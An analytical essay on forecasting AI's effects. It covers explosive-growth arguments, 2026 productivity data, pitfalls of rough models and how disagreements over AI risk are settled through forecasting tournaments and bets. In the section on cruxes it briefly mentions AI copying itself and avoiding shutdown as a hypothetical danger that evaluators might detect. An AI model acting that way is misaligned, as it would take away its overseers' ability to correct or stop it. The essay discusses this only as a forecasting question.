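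Besiroglu argued from the economics of ideas that doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce twice as much. They can also do twice as much research, and everybody can use the resulting ideas at once. In the past, the rate of human population growth limited this feedback. But AI workers run on chips, and a growing economy can buy more of those every year.

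Clancy replied with a model in which an invention requires every one of its tasks to be done, and the slowest task sets the pace. Suppose machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced people move to the remaining tasks. If ideas also get harder to find, so that each task takes 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this fitted the twentieth century, when machines took over much work and growth didn't accelerate.

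Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would most likely require automation to speed up or become complete. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would take over the remaining tasks. Besiroglu thought there would be enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as drug trials, building permits, crops that take a season to grow, skills nobody has written down, and customers who want a human. Besiroglu answered that researchers could run many experiments in parallel. He accepted that regulation might hold growth back but wasn't confident that it would, because the large sums at stake would give people strong incentives to remove the rules or get around them.

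Going from 20% to 90% automation cuts the share of work left to people from 80% to 10%, an eightfold reduction. If that took 20 years, productivity would grow by about 11% a year under Barak's third calculation. For growth of 20% a year, it would have to happen in about 11 years. So Besiroglu's timetable isn't enough on its own, and he also needs AI to be able to make up for scarce human work. He believed it could, and thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if AI never learned to do a quarter of all tasks. The harmonic mean allows only a fourfold rise in that case.

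The debate starts by assuming AI that can do "most or all" tasks, but "most" and "all" have very different implications. If AI can do most tasks, Clancy's bottlenecks apply and history is a reasonable guide. If it can do all of them, *ρ* is zero and those bottlenecks disappear.

It is also hard to say what share of the work AI has taken over. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell gave an example he had heard from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. She had to write him an email and then discuss its subject with him on a call. An AI might have written the email better and faster, but writing it herself was quicker overall because she would have had to learn the AI's wording before the call. Someone counting tasks would say that AI could do half of this job, but using it would not have saved her time. Trammell concluded that the gains from AI might arrive later than these models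 predict, and then more suddenly.

### Is GDP the right thing to measure?

Both sides of the debate measured growth by GDP. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even an extraordinary expansion of what people can have might not show up in it. Growth in real GDP is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by how much people spend on it:

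growth = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had without it. But as they get used to having plenty of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music. Once music takes 60% of spending, GDP growth is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%, and it eventually falls towards 1%.

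If the musicians later disappeared, GDP would fall further and end up lower than if there had never been any music, even though people would be eating the same food. So real GDP depends on the order of past events as well as on what people have now. This wouldn't happen if everyone had the same tastes and spent the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they were, but a starving person spends a much larger fraction of their income on food than a billionaire does.

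GDP is still a good guide to which of two countries is richer today, or whether a country is richer than it was a century ago, but Trammell argues that it may not show which of two possible futures is better. If AI made every existing product almost free and people spent their money on new products that were still scarce, measured growth might barely change. His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, roughly Clancy and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, but he takes much lower and much higher peaks seriously.

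### What the 2026 data can test

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). A month earlier, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had estimated the rate at 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Much of the growth came from building data centres. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

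But this is spending on AI, whereas the forecasts above are about AI's effect on productivity in the rest of the economy. The spending also adds less to GDP than its size suggests, because most of it goes on imports. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the data centre boom has raised spending by 1.3% of GDP, but that imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US GDP, accounts for about 1 percentage point of that. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would be without the boom, or 0.6% higher if the rise in the stock market is included. He also sees possible signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

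Output per hour is a better test. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in November, compared the third quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revises the increase to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Economists at the Federal Reserve think the causes of the recent improvement mostly predate generative AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far. Businesses are adopting it quickly, but most use it lightly or not at all.

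These figures are too imprecise to confirm Acemoglu's forecast, even if it is exactly right. The revision alone was 0.3 percentage points, five times the 0.06 points he expects AI to add in a year. The figures could show that he is wrong, but only if productivity growth rose by much more than he predicts and economists could trace the rise to AI. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points would be easier to detect, because they would double productivity growth from its 2007 to 2019 rate of 1.5% to 3%. An effect of that size hasn't appeared yet, though it still could as more companies adopt AI.

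GATE's forecast will be tested much sooner because it has a date. If the world economy grew by 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 33% a year for the next eight years to reach ten times its 2025 size by the end of 2034.

Another possible sign is a rise in the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The economist William Nordhaus proposed that this share would grow if machines were about to replace human work in general. When Trammell updated Nordhaus's measures, they were still flat. In the third quarter of 2026, however, workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series began in 1947. That fits Nordhaus's prediction, but any other cause of unusually high profits would also lower workers' share.

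The 2026 data provide almost no evidence about who was right in the debate on explosive growth. Clancy and Besiroglu were both predicting what would happen once AI could do most or all human tasks, so both would expect ordinary growth before then.

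## How do back-of-envelope models mislead?

We can't yet test most of the models in this debate against events, so we have to judge them partly by how they were built. Many are *back-of-envelope models*, short calculations that multiply or add a few rough estimates to get an answer to within a factor of ten or so. Such calculations can work well. At the first nuclear test, in 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi dropped pieces of paper as the blast passed. He estimated from how far they travelled that the bomb had released as much energy as 10 kilotons of TNT. The accepted figure is now 21 kilotons. But back-of-envelope models also go wrong in predictable ways, most of which we can at least partly fix.

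### Point estimates hide the spread

Suppose a model multiplies five factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is the error in one factor times the square root of the number of factors. The product could therefore be too high or too low by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12.

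If five inputs are each off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, their product is off by 3⁵, or 243. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the factor is about 70. Independent errors are often a poor assumption in AI forecasting, since an investment boom would bring more chips, more researchers and longer training runs at once.

Using only a best guess for each factor hides this spread. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how badly that can mislead. In 1950 Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even if each had only a small chance of hosting intelligent life, we would expect the galaxy to be full of civilisations, yet we see none. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation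 stays detectable.

Sandberg and colleagues start with an invented example in which the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess for each, 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range and repeats this many times (a *Monte Carlo simulation*), the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median is only about nine.

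Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges for the Drake equation give both an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a 52% chance that we are alone in it. The 52% depends heavily on their view that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. When they instead recombined values that other researchers had published, the chance was 30%. Using ranges therefore still takes judgement, but it makes authors state how uncertain they are. Fixed values hide some of that uncertainty, as they did in Biological Anchors and AI 2027.

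### Long chains of conditions

A plan with six steps, each 80% likely to succeed, has only a 26% chance of working. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. The steps include inventing the right algorithms (60%), making capable robots cheaply (60%), getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%).

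"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Its typical step has a probability of about 58%, which gives a final estimate of about 0.4%. Raising the typical step to 80% would raise the estimate to 11%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one. After Trump passed the first four, the same reasoning put his chance of winning at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

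One error Yudkowsky describes is failing to update on the earlier stages when estimating the later ones. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. If we don't know which kind we have, each stage considered alone has a 50% chance of being passed. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but the correct answer is about 27%, because a candidate that passes the first stage is probably strong and will probably pass the rest.

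Another error is leaving out alternative routes. If a second, independent route to the same goal also has a 26% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 46%. Finally, people dislike giving any stage a probability near 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The reverse error is also possible, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Someone who lists ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5% chance ends up with a total chance of about 40%. If each route really has a 1% chance, the total is under 10%.

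Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that they avoided the first two errors. They kept their steps general enough to cover different routes, and they raised their probabilities for war and regulation because both seemed more likely in a world where AGI was close. Their cost estimate now looks weaker. They assumed that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to write at its normal speed. It can't do nearly all human work, so this doesn't refute their 16% estimate, but it makes that estimate look low.

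Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman adds that building such a model makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid underestimating how much a plan requires.

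Multiplying the probabilities of each stage is valid if each is properly conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. But it is hard to imagine that success vividly enough to estimate the later probabilities well. One commenter noted that if the early stages of cryonics went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the odds at most later stages. Estimating the final probability directly is a useful check, because if the two answers differ greatly, at least one of them needs more work.

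### The model itself may be wrong

Error ranges on the inputs assume that the formula is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same objection to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

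Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat, so his theory was wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

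Small chances of error add up in a long argument. One safety analysis of a particle collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

For ordinary risks, a one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed hardly matters. But forecasting models of AI are much less reliable than arguments in physics, so even their moderate probabilities need correcting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framework is badly wrong, and that without it we would estimate 20%, which is within the 10% to 45% range of the judges in the contest they entered. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.3%, more than ten times their 0.4%. The same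 correction would lower a forecast of 99%.

Nobody can remove this uncertainty completely, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 1%. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation and asking a "red team" to attack it, much as outsiders did with AI 2027.

### A threshold inside the error range

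Some calculations give a yes-or-no answer that can flip when an input changes slightly. In Barak's 2022 formula, the cost of training a model with X trillion parameters reaches his limit of $100 billion at X = 14, near the bottom of his range for X of 10 to 100.

| Assumption about cost | Largest affordable X | Chance that the model is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Barak's formula | 14 | 15% |
| GPT-3 cost $20 million, the highest estimate, instead of $5 million | 7 | 0% |
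| Computation is 12 times cheaper, as it has since become | 49 | 69% |

The last column treats X as equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are based on the same reasoning with slightly different inputs, but they would seem to contradict each other if each row showed only "too expensive" or "affordable".

It helps to give the probability of crossing the threshold instead of a yes-or-no verdict. If we estimate the returns to research, *r*, at 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, there is a 75% chance that *r* is above 1, the threshold for an intelligence explosion. An estimate of 0.9 with the same error lowers that chance to 37%, whereas a verdict would flip from yes to no.

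If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, ten doublings take about six years when *r* is just below the line, at 0.95, and a little over four when it is just above, at 1.05. The difference becomes dramatic only if the process continues for much longer.

### Free parameters and shared assumptions

An author who wants a high answer and raises each of ten factors by 25% multiplies their product by about nine. If a second author wants a low answer and divides each factor by 1.25, the two results differ by a factor of about 87, though no single choice looks unreasonable. The bias need not be deliberate. Sandberg and colleagues note that answers to the Drake equation have tended to follow the optimism or pessimism of whoever used it.

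Authors can protect themselves by choosing their inputs before they see the result, and by showing how much the answer changes when each input does. They can also publish the code, which makes errors easier to find, though someone still has to look hard for them. The AI 2027 forecast took only about 300 lines of code, and titotal was able to examine it in his spare time. *The practical value of flawed models* describes another outsider who distrusted the superexponential curve and set its probability to roughly zero, but missed several other problems that titotal later found.

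Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they would have agreed anyway, for example because they use the same data. Suppose each of four forecasts has a typical error of four years. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts cuts the typical error to two years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75 because all four forecasts rely on the same data about computing power, averaging cuts it only to 3.6 years.

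In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are somewhat reassured that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these methods independent, which seems generous because the people who answer surveys and trade in the markets can read about the models. But they also ask for outsiders to attack the models' core assumptions and compare the models' predictions with events, which would provide better evidence than agreement between the methods.

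### What is easy to count

Suppose an answer is the product of two quantities, one known to within 10% and the other only to within a factor of ten. The answer is uncertain by a factor of about 10.02, and measuring the first quantity perfectly would reduce this only to 10. Researchers may still spend most of their time on the first quantity because they have data on it. Estimates of how many AI workers a company could run have this problem, since the number of chips is much better known than the number of tokens a job needs.

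Leaving out a factor because nobody can measure it is worse than guessing its value. When a model multiplies its factors, omitting one is the same as setting it to exactly 1. For example, comparing the price of tokens with a salary treats checking the AI's work as free. The remedy is to include the missing factor with a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

A good measure can also stop being good once people start aiming at it. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. They recommend adding new test questions every month, keeping some test sets secret, and paying more attention to how AI performs on real work.

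### Should anyone take these estimates literally?

Holden Karnofsky argued for years against taking rough calculations at face value before he defended Biological Anchors. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and objected to donors choosing charities with formulas made largely of guesses.

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Almost everyone would trust the older restaurant's rating more. To account for this, BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

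The general method is to combine an estimate with a *prior*, meaning what we expected before doing the calculation. If both follow bell curves, each gets a weight proportional to one divided by its variance, so a rough estimate gets little weight. (Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.) Suppose a model predicts economic growth of 20% a year, with a standard error of 10 points, and our prior is 2% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined estimate is 2.2%. If the prior's standard deviation is 5 points instead, the combined estimate rises to 5.6%. The answer therefore depends mostly on how closely we expect the future to resemble the past, which is what people already disagree about.

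Karnofsky thought extreme claims needed very large corrections. If the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of *X* with an error as large as *X* is corrected to *X*/(*X*² + 1). An estimate of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Toby Ord replied in the comments that he also adjusted estimates towards a prior, but that bell curves were the wrong shape for some problems, including the catastrophic risks in his own paper. The correction is smaller if the prior gives extreme outcomes a higher probability.

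*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that people who choose the option with the best estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten options are all really worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. Forecasts probably mislead in a similar way if the most striking ones spread furthest.

Karnofsky later distinguished between two styles of reasoning in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). *Sequence thinking* means putting every consideration into a single model and accepting the result. One bad or missing parameter can ruin the model. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, argued for cryonics by giving ten propositions probabilities of 50% to 80% each. If the probability of one were actually one in 100,000, the calculation would be worthless. A single large number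 can also dominate all the others. In comparisons between charities, the estimated value of colonising space tends to be either so high that nothing else matters or so low that it can be ignored.

*Cluster thinking* means judging a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans. An uncertain perspective gets limited weight, whatever it implies. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

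Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions. It requires stronger evidence for stranger conclusions, which protects people from clever but mistaken arguments but makes them slow to recognise a real break with the past. Sequence thinking is better at producing new ideas and making assumptions visible, and he thought the world needed more of it. One can therefore build an explicit model of AI progress and learn from it without basing a decision on it alone.

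### The case for rough models

People who don't use a model still make assumptions. Someone who feels sure that AI will never add more than 1% a year to growth is in effect assuming that AI will take over human work slowly. Writing that assumption down as a number gives other people something to dispute.

GiveWell saw the appeal of formulas that outsiders can check, but when a rough formula left out most of what a person knows, Karnofsky preferred to state an intuition and label it as one. This preference is reasonable for someone with long experience of similar cases, as a charity evaluator may have. Nobody has experience of general AI, so intuition has less of an advantage here.

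A model can still be useful when its answer is poor. GiveWell says its estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness probably helped more by making staff clarify and debate their views than by showing that some charities were better value than others.

Many decisions also have to be made before better estimates exist. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners may disagree about how likely a war is, but they prepare for it anyway if it is plausible and would do enough damage. A rough model can serve this purpose without giving the right date, as long as it shows that an early date is plausible enough to prepare for and what the first signs would be.

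### A checklist for published estimates

- Find the bridging assumption and ask whether you believe it.
- Look for a range on every input. If there are only best guesses, try a factor of two or three either way, and ask which errors would go in the same direction.
- In a chain of probabilities, imagine that the early steps have succeeded and estimate the later ones again. Then look for routes that skip a step.
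- Guess the chance that the whole model is wrong, decide what you would believe in that case, and average the two answers accordingly.
- Check whether a yes-or-no conclusion would change if one input moved within its range.
- Find the input that moves the answer most, and ask whether the author chose it before or after seeing the result.
- When several models agree, check whether they use the same data or the same people's judgements.
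- List what the formula leaves out, and ask whether any of it could matter more than what is included.
- Ask whether your decision would be the same at both ends of the range. If so, you don't need a better estimate.

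## Do forecasts and bets settle disagreements?

Critics can find mistakes in a forecasting model, but only events can show whether its answer was right. People who disagree about AI can therefore write down probabilities for events that may happen soon, and later see whose were more accurate. Exchanging probabilities might also help before the outcomes are known, if it shows the two sides where they disagree and gives someone a reason to change their mind.

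### Can discussion narrow the gap?

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger such as AI or nuclear war, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, first alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

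Perhaps they hadn't engaged closely enough with each other's arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this and other explanations with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

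| Median answer | Worried group | Unworried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

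The worried group's estimate was 250 times the other group's at the start and about 170 times at the end. Some of that change came from outside the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose the two groups because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, referred some of the worried participants. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how far experts in general disagree. The project was a better test of whether long discussion changes strongly held views, and the participants' views hardly changed.

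It did show more exactly what they disagreed about, which a debate about whether AI is dangerous at all would have missed. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they gave fairly similar odds of severe harm within a thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the unworried group thought people would stay in charge for about 400 years longer.

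### Why the best crux closed so little

The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

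A crux splits a forecast into two, one for each answer to a question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of a "yes". The participant would put the risk at 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these must average to the present forecast: 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

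This arithmetic makes it surprisingly hard for a crux to bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and an unworried one puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Both would raise their estimates if a certain event happened. The table compares two invented cases.

| | Both give the event a 20% chance | Worried person gives it 60%, unworried person 20% |
|---|---|---|
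| Worried person's forecast if it happens, or doesn't | 36%, or 16% | 28%, or 8% |
| Unworried person's forecast if it happens, or doesn't | 4.2%, or 0.2% | 4.2%, or 0.2% |
| Gap if it happens | 31.8 points | 23.8 points |
| Gap if it doesn't | 15.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Average gap | 19 points | 14.2 points, if the true chance is 40% |

When the two people agree about the event's chances, the gap between their views will, on average, be the same afterwards as it is now. It will probably shrink, but it may grow a lot. They can expect to converge only if they make different predictions about the event and the outcome would change at least one person's view.

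Few questions met both conditions. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI safe, while the unworried group cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many capabilities were poor cruxes, although forecasters measure these most often. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest surprising new evidence.

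They also point out that if one question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. That seems right, but it leaves open whether many small cruxes together could resolve most of the disagreement. The project didn't measure how the answers to different questions were correlated, so nobody can simply add up their effects.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for something to bet on. They had long disagreed about how AI would become very powerful. Christiano expected progress to be fast but fairly continuous, with large economic effects along the way. Yudkowsky thought progress could jump abruptly, with much less warning.

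Yudkowsky named several things he thought more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but if Yudkowsky was right, Yudkowsky might be able to collect only just before AI took over. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

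Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for the world's best high-school students. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be good enough for gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

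Christiano also calculated beforehand how strongly each result would favour one of them over the other. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would count two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one *bit* of evidence. No gold would favour Christiano by 0.92/0.84, or only about 1.1 to one. An observer who started undecided between them would move to 67% for Yudkowsky if there was a gold and 52% for Christiano if there wasn't.

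In July 2025 an AI did reach gold-medal level. OpenAI's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the company's description quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That is full marks on five problems. Neither company's system solved the sixth and hardest problem, so the results don't count against Christiano's 4% forecast in the same way.

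Even this fairly precise bet had several versions. The official challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, which neither system was. Yudkowsky had said he would stand by his odds that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred to count only an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano agreed.

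### What the gold medal was evidence for

Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said he would move somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems, and it didn't solve them. By his own account, the result should still have moved him towards Yudkowsky in their larger dispute.

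But he also thought the bet mainly tested his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. In his view, it was little evidence of whether progress is continuous in areas with heavy investment, because few people had invested in proving theorems. It also couldn't show whether trends can be extrapolated, because there was hardly a trend. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for reasons other than Yudkowsky's, and thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. They could all have won the bet without sharing Yudkowsky's views on how AI will take off.

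The bet was also unlikely from the start to provide much evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected information gain was only about 0.05 bits, because the most likely outcome, no gold, hardly favours either side. Gaining one bit would take about twenty such bets on average. Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets, and later withdrew a suggestion that observers should give Yudkowsky twice his weight after a win.

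More bets wouldn't necessarily help, because two theories can disagree about the end of a process while predicting the same things for most of it. Suppose one theory says AI ability will double every year, and a rival says it will double every year until it crosses an unknown threshold, then shoot up within weeks. If the rival gives the jump a 5% chance each year, an ordinary year favours the smooth theory by only about 1.05 to 1. After five ordinary years, someone who started out 50% confident in the smooth theory would be 56% confident. A jump would settle the disagreement immediately, but it might then be too late to act.

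The view that progress will be continuous doesn't imply any particular chance of a gold medal in 2025. To set his odds, Christiano also had to guess how difficult Olympiad problems are for machines and how much effort companies would put into solving them. He revised his odds after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. An error in those guesses wouldn't show that the theory was wrong.

### Who changes their mind after losing?

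*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar wager with Michael Vassar, who asked how winning such bets could change people's minds. The reply was that people were still said to be ahead in reasoning, and that little fundamental might remain once AI could beat them at mathematics.

Ege Erdil drew a very different lesson from the same kind of progress. In a 2025 podcast, he and Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, tried to explain why their timelines differed by a factor of about three. In 2023 Erdil had expected AI to take perhaps twice as long to reach Olympiad gold level as seemed likely by the time of the podcast. He admitted the error, but it barely changed his view. Mathematicians are a very small part of the economy, and he thought that planning, common sense and adaptability mattered far more and were improving much more slowly.

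Revenue growth did change his mind. In 2023 he had guessed that the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 to $100 billion, but by 2025 he expected them to reach it in 2028 or 2029, after only five or six. He cut his estimate for an AI that could do any remote job from about 40 years to 30. So a failed forecast can change someone's mind if it concerns a quantity that is important in their own theory. Even his revised revenue forecast was too slow, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

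That revenue figure comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared about 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of various groups. He thought superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which made that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

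### How Todd kept score

Todd made most of his formal forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he joined in August 2025. The panel questions the same people repeatedly over three years, so it can track how their forecasts change as well as how accurate they are. For the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science and medicine.

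| Quantity | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
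| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd counted a forecast as correct if the outcome fell inside the range he had given. He counted three successes and two misses, and in both misses he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecasts for the two tests were still higher than most of the panel's. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.

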